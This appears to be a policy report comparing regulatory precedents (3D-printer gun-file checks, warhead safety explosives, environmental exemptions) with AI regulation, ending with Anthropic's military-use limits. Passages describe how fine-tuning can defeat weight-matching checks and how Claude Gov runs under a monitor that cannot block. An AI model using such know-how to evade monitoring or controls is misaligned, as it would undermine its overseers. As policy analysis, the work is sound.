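ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) explains the common approach, in which experts write standards for software that compares each design sent to a printer with a library of known gun parts and rejects close matches. An engineering professor likened the software to a phone app that identifies a flower from a photograph. The requirement would begin in 2029, or later in New York if the experts decide the technology is not ready.

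The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analyses the bill as it stood that June. The state's Justice Department would publish performance standards by September 2028, and could adopt them from a standards body such as ASTM International. Manufacturers could build the check for gun files into the printer, or make a printer that accepts jobs only from an approved program that runs the check. They would certify each model to the state. From December 2029 nobody could sell a printer in California that the state had not listed, and each violation would carry a civil penalty of up to $25,000. Disabling the check to make guns would be a misdemeanour.

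The bill exempts printers that people already own and allows their private resale. It also exempts printers made solely for police and military gun-making, for several kinds of engineering company, and for film and theatre prop makers. By one industry estimate, the number of 3D printers worldwide has grown from about 30,000 in 2012 to more than 3 million, so unchecked machines would remain common for years after 2029, though they would eventually wear out.

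Compliance with this rule would be easier to check than with most. Manufacturers would certify their own printers, much as carmakers test their own cars, but an official who doubted a manufacturer's claim could buy a printer in a shop and send it test files.

### False matches, evasion and privacy

The more aggressively the software blocks gun parts, the more harmless objects it will block too. Suppose Californians send 10 million designs to their printers in a year and 100 of them are gun parts. If the software catches 95% of the gun parts and wrongly rejects one harmless design in 1,000, it blocks 95 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless designs, so more than 99% of its refusals are mistakes. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever gun parts are rare. Biologists had the same problem with Claude Fable 5's classifiers.

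The owner of a checked printer therefore has a small capability penalty. Under AB 2047, the standards would set acceptable rates for both kinds of error, and they could not require the software to catch every gun.

Evasion may be the more serious objection. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that criminals would alter their designs or print them elsewhere. The association supports both states' legislation, but Decker said "it's not going to work". The California Rifle & Pistol Association, which opposes AB 2047, adds that people could buy printers in other states, while law-abiding hobbyists and small businesses would pay for certification through higher prices.

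Supporters reply that the technology exists. A manager at Physna, which sells shape-matching software, called the method mature and already in use, though the company would profit from the mandate. Everytown, which sponsors the bill, says the state would evaluate the technology before requiring anyone to install it. The standards would only have to make foreseeable evasion much less likely, not stop every determined criminal.

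Whether the check is worth doing depends on who prints guns. Everytown's examples include a San Jose teenager with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. The check is most likely to stop a teenager with an ordinary shop-bought printer. An organised seller has more reason to find an old printer or one from another state.

The software raises privacy concerns because it has to examine every design, and almost all designs are lawful. A check that runs inside the printer does not need to send the design anywhere, but an online service lets a company see everything its customers make. The California bill allows more than one arrangement and requires regular updates so that the software can recognise new gun designs. Some of the users with the most valuable secrets, such as aerospace and car companies, could buy exempt printers, but a lone inventor could not.

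The committee also raised a constitutional doubt, because requiring a manufacturer to install particular software might count as compelled speech. It thought the software was arguably functional, which would help the state under the Third Circuit's test, but it called limiting a machine that makes many other things "a new step".

### What the recovery figures can show

Police in 20 American cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024, according to Everytown. AB 2047's author calls this a 1,000% increase, although a tenfold rise is an increase of about 900%.

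Even the later number is small compared with the number of other ghost guns, most of which come from kits. Los Angeles police alone recovered 1,921 ghost guns of all kinds in 2021. Nationally, police and other agencies sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The Justice Department report with those national totals did not count printed guns separately. Its totals also cover different places and years from Everytown's count, so dividing one by the other would not give the printed share.

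The 20-city count includes only guns that police found and recognised as printed, so part of the rise may come from officers learning what to look for. Some of the cases supporters cite are also weaker evidence than they seem. The bill's author mentions three printers and 167 firearms that police seized in Santa Rosa, but 150 of those guns had their serial numbers removed, which suggests they were made in factories.

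These figures don't measure the effect of any law. Nobody has compared New Jersey's numbers with those of a similar state that did not restrict the files, and the printer laws have not taken effect. The Liberator files had been online for about seven years when the 20-city count stood at 32, so having the files was evidently not enough. Over the same period printers became much cheaper and more common, and some now cost a few hundred dollars. This modestly supports treating the printer as the bottleneck, although better designs may have contributed just as much.

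### What corresponds to the printer for AI

Rules about files probably slow casual access, since a curious person in New Jersey now has to look harder. But they cannot recall copies, which is why New York and California turned to 3D printers. Regulators worried about open-weight AI models face the same problem and would need to find an equivalent of the printer to regulate.

One candidate is the computer that runs the model. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 2.8 terabytes, roughly a hundred times what a good home graphics card can hold. Running the full model requires buying or renting expensive servers, and the companies that rent out servers on that scale are far easier to regulate than millions of printer owners. This advantage shrinks as smaller models acquire the same abilities through distillation or better training.

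It is also harder to recognise a banned AI model than a banned gun part. A gun part has to keep roughly its proper shape to work, which limits how far anyone can disguise it. A little further training can change nearly every number in a model's file while preserving its abilities, so checking against a library of banned weights would miss the altered copy. The hardware could instead screen the model's requests and answers, but monitoring users' conversations would be much more intrusive than checking the shape of a plastic part.

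Another candidate is whatever turns a model's advice into physical harm. For biological weapons, this could be the companies that make DNA to order, some of which already check orders for dangerous sequences. They resemble the printer more closely than a chip does, because they make the dangerous thing and can refuse to. A hacking attack needs no such supplier, because the model's output is a program that can do damage as soon as someone runs it. For these attacks, regulators could target only the computers that run the model and the ones the program attacks.

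## Safer explosives in American nuclear warheads

The American government relaxed its controls on gun files partly because the files gave nobody a critical military advantage. Nuclear warheads do give one, and the armed forces have had to decide more than once whether to accept a less capable warhead to reduce the risk of an accident. The Air Force accepted this trade-off for most of its weapons. The Navy refused it in 1983, and every warhead on its submarines still contains the more dangerous explosive.

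### What the safer explosive gains and loses

A nuclear warhead contains chemical explosive as well as plutonium. Designers build American warheads so that an accidental blast is extremely unlikely to start a nuclear explosion, and in several crashes the chemical explosive has gone off without causing one. But the blast can scatter plutonium, which is highly carcinogenic when inhaled.

In 1966 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refuelling tanker over Spain. The explosive in two of the bombs detonated on impact near the village of Palomares. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel, 2019) reports that 1,600 American servicemen spent almost three months cleaning up the fields. In 1968 another crash scattered plutonium at Thule in Greenland. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (Mello, 1995), written for an anti-nuclear group, counts 32 serious accidents with American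 nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Palomares and Thule are the only two in which an explosion is known to have spread plutonium.

Insensitive high explosive is much harder to set off by accident than ordinary explosive. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reports that ordinary explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs 1,200 to 1,300, far faster than a B-52 flies. It estimates that an explosion after a crash could contaminate about 100 square kilometres, compared with about one square kilometre for a fire.

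Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound as conventional high explosive. A designer who needs the same energy has to use about 50% more by weight, which makes the warhead bulkier and heavier.

The Senate Armed Services Committee strongly recommended in 1978 that all future nuclear weapons use the safer explosive, and the first weapons with it entered the arsenal a year later. By the beginning of 1990 only a quarter of the arsenal had it. The absence of further plutonium accidents after Thule is therefore in large part because in 1968 the Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air.

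### Why the Air Force accepted the loss and the Navy refused

All American nuclear bombs and cruise missile warheads now have insensitive explosive. Aircraft carry these weapons and were involved in about 84% of the serious accidents, by Mello's count. A large bomber can also carry a somewhat heavier bomb without losing much performance. The Air Force also chose the safer explosive for the W87 warhead, which it first put on its large MX missile in the 1980s.

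The trade-off was harder for weapons with little room to spare. The Army's nuclear artillery shells had to fit inside a gun barrel, and the armed forces left the safer explosive out of them because it would have severely reduced their performance.

The Navy made its choice in 1983, when it was planning the W88 warhead for its new Trident II submarine missile. The missile had to fit inside the submarine, so the Navy could not make it bigger. According to Drell and colleagues, using the safer explosive would have meant accepting slightly less powerful warheads, giving up perhaps 10% of the missile's maximum range, or carrying seven warheads per missile instead of eight. With seven, the Navy would have needed eight missiles to carry the warheads that seven could otherwise carry, a 14% tax on Leike's measure.

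Range mattered because a submarine that can fire from farther away has more ocean to hide in. A Stanford study calculated that a safer rocket fuel would have shortened the missile's range by less than 4% but shrunk the submarines' patrol area by 8 to 13%. A 10% loss of range would presumably have shrunk that area much more.

Officials also thought the safer explosive's safety advantage for the Navy was minor "to the point of insignificance". The Navy's missiles are kept on submarines and at a few guarded bases, and no accident with them had ever scattered plutonium.

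### The Drell panel and the Navy's reply

Drell, Foster and Townes wrote their report for the House Armed Services Committee, which had asked for an independent review of nuclear weapons safety. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist, chaired the panel. The panel found that new computer simulations had shown the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation to be greater for some warheads than officials had believed. It also called the safer explosive "perhaps now the most important step" for preventing the spread of plutonium.

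The panel wanted every nuclear weapon carried by aircraft to have the safer explosive and saw no technical reason for delay. It was more cautious about missiles, and asked for an immediate national review of whether to keep missiles whose warheads lacked it. The W88 was an urgent case because production had stopped when the factory that made its plutonium parts shut down, giving the government a chance to redesign the warhead. The panel left that decision to the review, but pointed out that if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile, a safer Trident II could fly farther than the existing one.

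In 1992 Robert Barker, the Pentagon official responsible for nuclear weapons, told the Senate that the Air Force and Navy had evaluated all their nuclear missiles and found too little evidence to justify changing the warheads or the rocket fuel. In May 1993 Rear Admiral John Mitchell, who ran the Navy's missile programme, said that changing the W88 would bring "no gain in safety".

The Navy did change how it loaded missiles into submarines. Crews had been loading them with the warheads already attached, so an accident on the dock might have detonated the rocket fuel right next to the warheads. They began attaching the warheads after loading the missile. The panel had said this would remove the danger from loading accidents, so the Navy had dealt with the most worrying case without reducing the missiles' range.

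Mitchell's claim of "no gain" still seems too strong, because the Navy had to transport and store the warheads on land, where a fire or crash could set off ordinary explosive. A small remaining gain seems more plausible.

### What it would have cost to change the W88

John Deutch, a senior Pentagon official, told a House panel in 1993 that giving the W88 the safer explosive would cost more than $3 billion and would not be worth it. The Navy has fewer than 400 W88s, according to Roll Call's *Trump team's case for new nuke cites risks in current arsenal* (2020), so his estimate comes to more than $7.5 million per warhead.

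Other estimates covered somewhat different changes. Mello cites Drell and Bob Peurifoy's estimate of $1.6 billion to $1.8 billion. The physicist John Harvey and his colleague Stefan Michalowski studied seven ways of making the Trident missiles safer, and the Stanford University News Service reported their cost estimates as $1.8 billion to $5 billion, with delays of two to five years. In their journal article *Nuclear weapons safety* (1994), Harvey and Michalowski concluded that the military effects would be minor, especially with fewer warheads on each missile.

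The expected benefit was small if measured only in lives. Mello recounts a calculation by Steve Fetter and Frank von Hippel, who imagined the explosive in ten W88s going off at the Trident base near Seattle while the wind blew towards the city. They estimated that about 1,000 people would eventually die of cancer. If the chance of this was one in 1,000 each year, the expected loss was one life a year. They put the cost of the safer explosive at about $100 million for each death avoided, compared with at most $300,000 for highway safety improvements. Their figure implies a service life of about ten years for the new warheads. Over 30 years, the cost per life would fall to around $33 million, still more than 100 times the highway figure.

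Counting only lives leaves out the risk to the Trident programme itself, which the Navy had reason to care about. Harvey and Michalowski thought that cleaning up a contaminated city could cost billions of dollars, and that public anger could end the programme altogether. They wrote that the programme would have survived a major accident at the height of the Cold War, but very likely would not by 1993. On this view, the safer explosive was also a way to protect the deterrent.

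The opportunity to switch explosives soon passed. A 1992 law stopped American nuclear tests for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more before October 1996, partly so that the weapons laboratories could add specific safety features. Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist, had estimated that the switch would take about six tests for each warhead type. Von Hippel, who opposed further testing and attended the meeting at which the laboratories presented their plans, recalls that the safer explosive for submarine warheads was the only new safety feature they proposed. The Navy had already vetoed it. President Clinton then extended the halt, and the United States has not tested a nuclear weapon since. Even Drell later advised against changing the nuclear parts of existing warheads, because nobody could test the result.

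### What the Navy has decided since

The Navy had another chance to adopt insensitive explosive when the W88's explosive needed replacing. In 2014 the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Defense and Energy departments jointly make decisions about warheads, added the replacement to a refurbishment that was already planned. The Navy admiral in charge said the new explosive would not be insensitive (Jacobson 2014, *Nuclear Weapons Council Debating Expanding Scope of W88 Alt 370*). Replacing the explosive added about $530 million to a $1.5 billion programme (Jacobson 2015, *As NNSA Steadies LEP Workload, FPU on Navy Portion of Interoperable Warhead*). Breaking Defense (2025) reports that the last refurbished W88 was finished in 2025, and the new explosive is meant to keep the warhead in service into the late 2030s.

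This choice also weakened a plan to end the use of ordinary explosive. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2015), an arsenal with only insensitive explosive was one of the Obama administration's three main goals for modernising its warheads. The plan depended partly on warheads that the Air Force and Navy would share, and the Navy was sceptical. Refurbishing the W88 let the government postpone the Navy's version to 2035.

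In 2018 the Nuclear Weapons Council decided to replace the Air Force's W78, an older missile warhead with ordinary explosive, with the W87-1, a new version of the W87. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* gives a 2023 estimate of $15.9 billion for the W87-1. That is far more than anyone expected the W88 change to cost, but it pays for a whole new warhead, and refurbishing the W78 would have cost a similar amount.

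The Navy's next warhead, the W93, will use insensitive explosive, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that builds American warheads (The Washington Times, 2024). The W93 is due to enter development engineering in fiscal year 2027, with a budget request of $1.1 billion. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which is designing its nuclear parts, expects the warhead to be on submarines from the mid-2030s, about half a century after the Navy turned down the safer explosive for the W88.

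The loss matters less now. Physics Today's *Take your pick* explains that eight warheads with the bulkier explosive would not have fitted on a Trident II, but each missile now carries only four or five, so there is room for them. The W93 can also reuse nuclear components from earlier tests.

In a 2020 paper asking Congress to fund the W93, the government mainly argued that a lighter warhead would give the missile more range and let submarines stay further from their enemies. It mentioned safer storage as an additional advantage. If the W93 is lighter than the current warheads despite its weaker explosive, the designers must have saved weight elsewhere, and the Navy would get a safer weapon without the loss of range that it refused to accept in 1983.

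### When the armed forces accepted a weaker weapon

The Air Force had to clean up plutonium it had scattered over another country, but the Navy never had such an accident. The Navy was willing to act when its own crews were at risk. *NAVY formalizes a program to reduce the sensitivity of naval ordnance* reports that the Navy added about $20 million to its budget in the 1970s for work on less sensitive explosives in its non-nuclear weapons. It renamed that effort the Insensitive Munitions programme in 1983, the same year it chose conventional high explosive for the W88.

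The military and civilians can share the risk, as they did at Palomares. But an accident on a ship kills sailors, while plutonium from the Trident base would have harmed mostly civilians.

The services also accepted the safer explosive only where they thought deterrence would remain adequate despite the lost capability. Bombers could carry the extra weight, but in 1983 the Navy believed its missiles needed their full range with all eight warheads. It softened its position only when the missiles carried fewer.

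No outside regulator could overrule these judgements. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the full version of the Drell panel's report, quotes a Pentagon directive that called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". A 1983 agreement with the Energy Department similarly allowed ordinary explosive wherever operational requirements made it necessary. The service that used a weapon always chaired the groups that reviewed its safety. The panel saw a conflict of interest because most members of these groups were officers or civilians who reported to that service.

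The Navy still combines the roles. In a 2021 statement published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, the director of its missile programme listed programme manager, safety lead and "regulatory lead" among his duties. Wolfe (2026), in testimony for the Navy, called the safety, security and reliability of its nuclear weapons the programme's highest priority and said the programme strictly complies with the official safety standards, which the Defense Department itself writes.

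Self-regulation was slow even when the risk was well known. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire on a parked bomber might detonate one of the Air Force's short-range missiles. The Air Force kept the missiles on bombers that were ready to take off until June 1990, when the defence secretary removed them after the concerns became public. Congress could embarrass the services and control their budgets, but its 1978 recommendation on explosives did not bind them.

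The W88 resembles a safer AI design on some of the four differences. The Navy could not separate the safety penalty from the weapon's performance, because extra weight in the warhead meant less range or fewer warheads. Outsiders could not check the safety claims, because the panel's findings on individual weapons are secret. Unlike an AI model, however, a warhead cannot be copied by downloading it.

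Safer warheads and safer AI designs are most alike in their effect on military value. An army might well accept a safer but less capable AI system if failures would otherwise kill its own soldiers and its missions did not depend on the lost ability. But a hacking agent that spread beyond its target would mostly harm civilians, as would plutonium drifting towards Seattle.

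## National-security exemptions from environmental and safety law

The armed forces write the safety standards for their own nuclear warheads, but their bases are subject to pollution laws passed by Congress. These laws apply to a base much as they do to a private factory, and they allow the president to lift a requirement temporarily when the national interest demands it. The best-known exemptions used to be for the military, but since April 2025 President Trump has also exempted about 200 commercial plants, including coal power stations, chemical works and factories that sterilise medical equipment.

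### Who grants an exemption, and on what finding

The exemption clauses are similar because Congress modelled the later ones on those in the Clean Air Act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions for Military Activities in Federal Environmental Laws* (2002). In each case below, the president decides whether to grant the exemption.

| Law | What the president may exempt | Required finding | Longest term |
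|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Water Act, section 313 | Federal sources of water pollution | Paramount interest of the United States | 1 year |
| Clean Air Act, section 118 | Federal sources of air pollution | Paramount interest | 1 year |
| Clean Air Act, section 112(i)(4) | Any stationary source of hazardous air pollutants | Technology is not available, and national security interest | 2 years |
| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | Federal waste sites | Paramount interest | 1 year |
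| Superfund law | Cleanup at Defense and Energy department sites | Necessary to protect national security interests | 1 year |

The president can renew all of these exemptions. The clauses for federal facilities contain no criteria for deciding whether an activity qualifies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions from Environmental Law for the Department of Defense (DOD)* (2008), so the president has wide discretion.

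The Clean Water Act clause, printed in the U.S. Code's *Federal facilities pollution control* (2010), does not let the president excuse a facility from the standards for new sources or for toxic pollutants. Lack of money justifies an exemption only if the president has asked Congress for the money and Congress has failed to provide it. Each January the president must send Congress a list of the past year's exemptions, with reasons. The president can separately exempt weapons, aircraft, vehicles and other property that is "uniquely military in nature", but must reconsider those exemptions every three years.

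Section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act sets a stricter test than the water clause but applies much more widely. The president must determine both that the technology to meet a standard is not available and that an exemption is in the national security interest. An exemption can cover any plant, regardless of who owns it, and lasts twice as long. It also applies to hazardous pollutants such as mercury and the carcinogen ethylene oxide, whereas the water clause does not let the president waive toxic standards. The president must report each exemption to Congress. Neither clause mentions court review.

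### Secret waste at Groom Lake

In 1994, workers at Area 51, a secret Air Force base near Groom Lake, Nevada, and the widow of a former worker filed two lawsuits alleging that the base had burned hazardous waste in open pits and that the fumes had made people ill. They sought to make the EPA inspect the base in one suit, and to make the Air Force obey the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on waste, in the other.

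The EPA inspected the base during the litigation, which resolved most of the first suit. The waste law normally gives the public access to inspection results, but the EPA's report was classified. The judge ruled in 1995 that the government had to release the results or obtain a presidential exemption, and President Clinton granted one that September.

The law limits exemptions to a year, so the government has to keep renewing the one for the Air Force's base near Groom Lake. The renewal of 18 September 2001, published in the Federal Register as *Classified Information Concerning the Air Force's Operating Location Near Groom Lake, Nevada* (2001), excused the base only from disclosing classified information to unauthorised people. The Air Force still had to handle its waste legally, but the public could not find out whether it did. A lawsuit against the Air Force failed because the government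 persuaded the courts that the evidence was a state secret.

### Navy sonar and *Winter v. NRDC*

Starting in 2002, the Pentagon asked Congress for broader exemptions from six environmental laws. It argued that case-by-case exemptions were too burdensome to seek for the number of exercises it held on hundreds of bases, and that their one- or two-year limits did not suit continuous training. Congress granted exemptions from rules protecting migratory birds and marine mammals and from some habitat rules for endangered species, but refused exemptions from air pollution, solid waste and Superfund requirements.

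In March 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Pentagon had not made a sound case for these last three. Environmental rules had led the services to cancel, delay or change some training, but the data did not show that this had hampered overall readiness. GAO also found no instance in which the bird and endangered-species exemptions had harmed the environment.

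The marine mammal exemption was the contentious one. Warships find quiet submarines by sending out loud pulses of mid-frequency sound, which can disturb or injure whales. In June 2006 the defence secretary exempted this sonar from the marine mammal law for six months, and in January 2007 he exempted it for two years. Environmental groups sued under other laws instead, including the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions in advance and has no general exemption for defence.

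In January 2008 a federal judge allowed the Navy's exercises off southern California to continue only under conditions. President George W. Bush then exempted the exercises from a law on coastal management, and the White House's Council on Environmental Quality used emergency powers to approve a substitute for the usual environmental study. The lower courts still kept the conditions.

The Navy accepted most of the conditions but took two to the Supreme Court. These required it to switch off its sonar when a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards, and to reduce power when layers of water at different temperatures made sound carry unusually far. The Navy said crews would lose realistic practice. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Court lifted both conditions. It held that the Natural Resources Defense Council and the other environmental groups had to show that irreparable harm was likely, not merely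 possible, and that even if they did, the interest in realistic training outweighed the harm to whales.

The Court left open whether the government's emergency arrangements were lawful and said that military interests do not always prevail. Similarly, in 1971 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, doubted the environmental study for an underground nuclear test but refused to stop the test. In both cases the military got relief through the judges' choice of remedy, with no time limit and no report to Congress.

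The sonar conditions resemble a capability penalty more closely than most environmental rules do, because they would have changed what the crews could practise. The Navy could not have complied by buying equipment such as a filter.

### Vehicles and fighter jets

Some exemptions need no decision by the president. Federal crash standards do not apply to vehicles built to military specifications and sold directly to the armed forces. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA exempt new vehicles and engines from exhaust limits for reasons of national security, and tactical vehicles can skip the emission inspections that many civilian drivers face. There are good practical reasons for these exemptions. For example, modern diesel emission controls need low-sulphur fuel, which an army cannot count on finding abroad. The exemptions also have a clear boundary, since civilian buyers cannot claim them for ordinary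 cars.

The water clause is still used for its original purpose. *Presidential Determination Concerning the Air Force's Jet Fighter Training Operations*, issued by President Trump in April 2026, exempts training in Idaho, Oregon and Nevada from water pollution requirements for one year. It leaves the standards for new sources and toxic pollutants in place, as the law requires. The determination mentions a pending lawsuit by the Oregon Natural Desert Association over the training, and adds that the Air Force may never have needed a water permit. It states that the exemption is in the country's paramount interest but does not explain why.

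### From military bases to chemical plants

In March 2025 the EPA set up an email address where companies could request exemptions under section 112(i)(4) of the Clean Air Act while it reconsidered nine rules on toxic air pollution. The EPA's *Clean Air Act Section 112 Presidential Exemption Information* gives a deadline of 31 March, which left companies less than three weeks to apply. ProPublica obtained at least 3,000 pages of the resulting emails for *Trump Exempted Some of the Nation's Biggest Polluters From Air Quality Rules* (Olalde, 2026). The EPA told ProPublica that the agency's air quality experts had no meaningful role in deciding who got an exemption.

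President Trump signed seven proclamations in 2025 exempting facilities from air-emissions rules, four of them on 17 July (Sowecke and Self, 2025, *Trump Air Emissions Carveouts Cloud The Regulatory Picture*). They covered more than 180 facilities in six industries. An eighth followed in July 2026. The table relies mainly on *Challenging Toxic Air Exemptions*, a Just Security article by a lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), which is suing over the exemptions.

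| Industry | Exempted plants | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Coal power | 71, about a third of the industry | April and July 2025 |
| Chemical manufacturing | 70, about a third of the plants under the rule | July 2025 and July 2026 |
| Commercial sterilisation | Nearly 45% | July 2025 |
| Taconite, a low-grade iron ore | The whole industry | July 2025 |
| Copper smelting | One of two operating smelters | October 2025 |
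| Coke, a fuel for making steel | The whole industry, 11 plants | November 2025 |

By October 2026, the exemptions covered 202 facilities in 39 states and Puerto Rico, according to *How Trump Gave the Worst Polluters a Free Pass* (Lipton and Joselow, 2026). About 3.3 million people live within three miles of at least one of them.

The exemptions apply to rules that the EPA issued or tightened in 2024. For coal plants, the relief covers limits on mercury and other toxic metals; their scrubbers control sulphur dioxide under other rules. The chemical rule was expected to have the larger effect. The EPA had estimated that it would remove more than 6,200 tons of toxic pollution and cut the related cancer risk near chemical plants by 96%.

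The White House defends the July 2026 relief as a way to protect supply chains. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Grants Further Regulatory Relief from Burdensome EPA Restrictions*, states that the chemical plants make ingredients for semiconductors, medical sterilisation and defence systems. The White House argues that if costly or unattainable standards forced such plants to close, the country would depend more on foreign suppliers and might lack sterile equipment for its troops. The fact sheet also states that the necessary technology is often not commercially viable. The exempted chemical plants must still meet the standards that applied before the 2024 rules.

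The challengers first dispute the finding that the technology was unavailable. According to NRDC, the EPA's own evidence in the coal case showed that most of the industry, including a majority of the exempted plants, already had and used the equipment. NRDC's *Texas Environmental Justice Advocacy Services v. Trump* describes many of the chemical requirements as working practices, such as checking for leaks more often and not delaying repairs, rather than equipment. In October 2025 the EPA concluded that coke plants would not face significant immediate difficulty complying, but six weeks later the president determined that the technology was not available.

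Much of this dispute depends on the word "available". According to the complaint Earthjustice (2025) filed, the coke proclamation defined it as existing "in a commercially viable form", which makes cost part of the test. Some industry lawyers defend this definition by arguing that nobody would call a technology available if its cost were wildly out of proportion to its benefit. That argument is reasonable for a machine that only one supplier can build at a ruinous price, but weak for one that most plants have already installed.

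### Whether anyone had used the clause before

The challengers say section 112(i)(4) had never been used before these exemptions, and NRDC's *A Free Pass to Polluters* counts 55 years without a use. The claim is well supported, because the president must report every exemption to Congress and an earlier one should have left a record. Government lawyers defending the exemptions have also not cited an earlier example.

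The history note in the U.S. Code's *Hazardous air pollutants* shows that Congress added section 112 on 31 December 1970, a little over 54 years before the first exemption. The original exemption clause had a different number and a slightly tougher test, under which the president had to find that the plant's operation was required for reasons of national security. In 1990, Congress changed the test to whether the exemption is in the country's national security interests.

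### What the courts may review

Environmental and community groups have brought five lawsuits in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., arguing that the president exceeded the authority Congress gave him. The U.S. Department of Justice replies in its *Defendants' Reply Memorandum in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that no court may decide the question.

They first argue that the Clean Air Act specifies which EPA actions courts can review, and how, but provides no review of the president's exemptions. Since the president must report exemptions to Congress, they infer that Congress meant to supervise the exemptions itself. They add that a court cannot order a president to reverse a discretionary decision, and that there is no EPA action for a court to undo because the exemptions take effect without the agency.

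If the court does review the exemptions, the lawyers want it to ask only whether the president made the required determination. They say the clause covers "any" source and "any" standard, so whole industries qualify. They also say it does not require the president to name the missing technology or give evidence. They point out that another part of the Act counts production processes and techniques as technology, which would bring the leak checks within the clause.

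If the court agrees that the president need only state the finding, a plant that already meets the standard could get an exemption on the ground that meeting it is impossible. The government argues that the power is minor because an exemption lasts at most two years and takes away nobody's rights, but according to the EPA's own page, the president can renew it.

Judges have not always deferred when this administration has cited national security. *The Limits of Deference* (McPherson 2026), a paper from Harvard's environmental law programme, describes how the Interior Department halted five offshore wind projects on security grounds in December 2025. Judges temporarily allowed all five to proceed. But the department, as an agency, must give reasons for its decisions under a law that does not apply to the president, so challengers to the president's air exemptions face a harder legal test than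 the wind companies did.

Two other recent rulings went against the administration on related questions. In September 2026, a federal court found that the Energy Department had exceeded its authority by forcing a Michigan coal plant to stay open past its planned retirement, according to PBS News' *Federal court rejects Trump administration order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026). A judge also ruled against the administration's attempt to have a Clean Air Act suit against the AI company SpaceXAI dismissed, according to Planetizen's *Trump does not have free reign to dismiss Clean Air Act violations* (2026). Neither case involved section 112(i)(4), so they are weak evidence of how the five suits will end.

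Those suits have moved slowly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Air Alliance Houston v. Trump*, the judge paused the coal case from September 2025 to March 2026 because the EPA was reconsidering the underlying rule, and a repeal would leave the court nothing to decide. In March 2026 another judge combined the chemical, coke, taconite and sterilisation cases to settle their shared threshold questions. All five were pending in August, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

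More plants received exemptions in July 2026, days before they had to start complying with parts of the chemical rule, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Trump Administration Hands Out Unlawful Air Pollution Exemptions to More Petrochemical Facilities* (2026).

### Oil and gas in the Gulf

The Endangered Species Act lets a committee of senior officials, nicknamed the God Squad, exempt a federal project even if it might wipe out a species. The committee normally weighs the project's benefits against the alternatives, but it must grant the exemption if the defence secretary finds it necessary for national security.

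McPherson writes that Congress added the national-security exemption to the Endangered Species Act in 1978 and that no administration used it until March 2026. That month, the Endangered Species Committee exempted oil and gas activities in the Gulf of Mexico from the Act's requirement that federal agencies avoid jeopardising endangered species. Several groups have sued.

As with the toxic air exemptions, a commercial industry has benefited from a clause that had gone unused for decades. The Gulf clause gives the president's officials even more freedom, because it requires only the defence secretary's finding, with no second test like the one on technology.

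### Sparing defence or hollowing out the rule

Exemptions can help strict rules survive. Congress could put military bases under the pollution laws partly because it also allowed exemptions in emergencies, and the exemption at Groom Lake left the waste rules in force. No president invoked the air pollution exemption for over half a century after it became available. GAO found that the bird and endangered-species exemptions had done no known harm, which also supports this view, at least for exemptions that apply only to the military.

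The alternative view is that exemptions hollow out the rules once any industry can claim that it matters to national security. The evidence for this is now strong for section 112(i)(4). The 2024 taconite and coke rules bind no plant in either industry for two years. Lipton and Joselow report that after the exemptions, the president's appointees worked to dismantle the regulations themselves. An exemption can therefore last until the rule is gone, which makes the two-year limit much less of a safeguard. Exemptions also reward plants that waited, because a company that bought the equipment early has to compete with exempted rivals that did not, and next time it has a reason to email a request for an exemption instead.

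How widely an exemption is used seems to depend mainly on who can request it. The clauses for federal facilities cover only the government's own property, so few can claim them. Section 112(i)(4) covers every plant that emits a listed pollutant, and many of these plants could claim a national-security interest because almost every industry sells something that an army uses. The technology test was supposed to limit the number of claims, but it can do so only if someone outside the White House checks that it is met.

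Most of these plants face an ordinary compliance cost, so the rule can weaken defence only by raising prices or closing the plant. An outsider can test a claim that it would do so, for instance by looking up whether the plant already meets the standard.

A safer AI design could reduce a military system's performance, as the sonar conditions would have reduced the realism of the Navy's training. An official who claimed that such a rule harmed defence would often be right, and outsiders would struggle to tell when the claim was exaggerated. Some lawmakers have avoided case-by-case decisions by excluding the military from the law, as the European Union did in its AI Act. Military and civilian uses are harder to separate for AI than for tactical vehicles, because the same model can write code for a bank and for an army. An exempted model could also be stolen and copied, unlike a coke plant.

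## Anthropic's limits on military use and the Pentagon

The pollution laws passed by Congress let a president exempt the armed forces from their rules. In early 2026, the Pentagon objected to limits on military use that came from a supplier, Anthropic, rather than from Congress. When Anthropic would not drop them, the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk.

### Two limits in a contract

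American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts the history, which is mostly undisputed. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national-security work, and that July it signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

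Anthropic had already loosened its safeguards for these customers. Its commercial product has safeguards that can intervene when they detect harmful activity, such as the classifiers around Fable 5. Claude Gov has only a monitor that records risk scores. The monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon also allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which the AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself.

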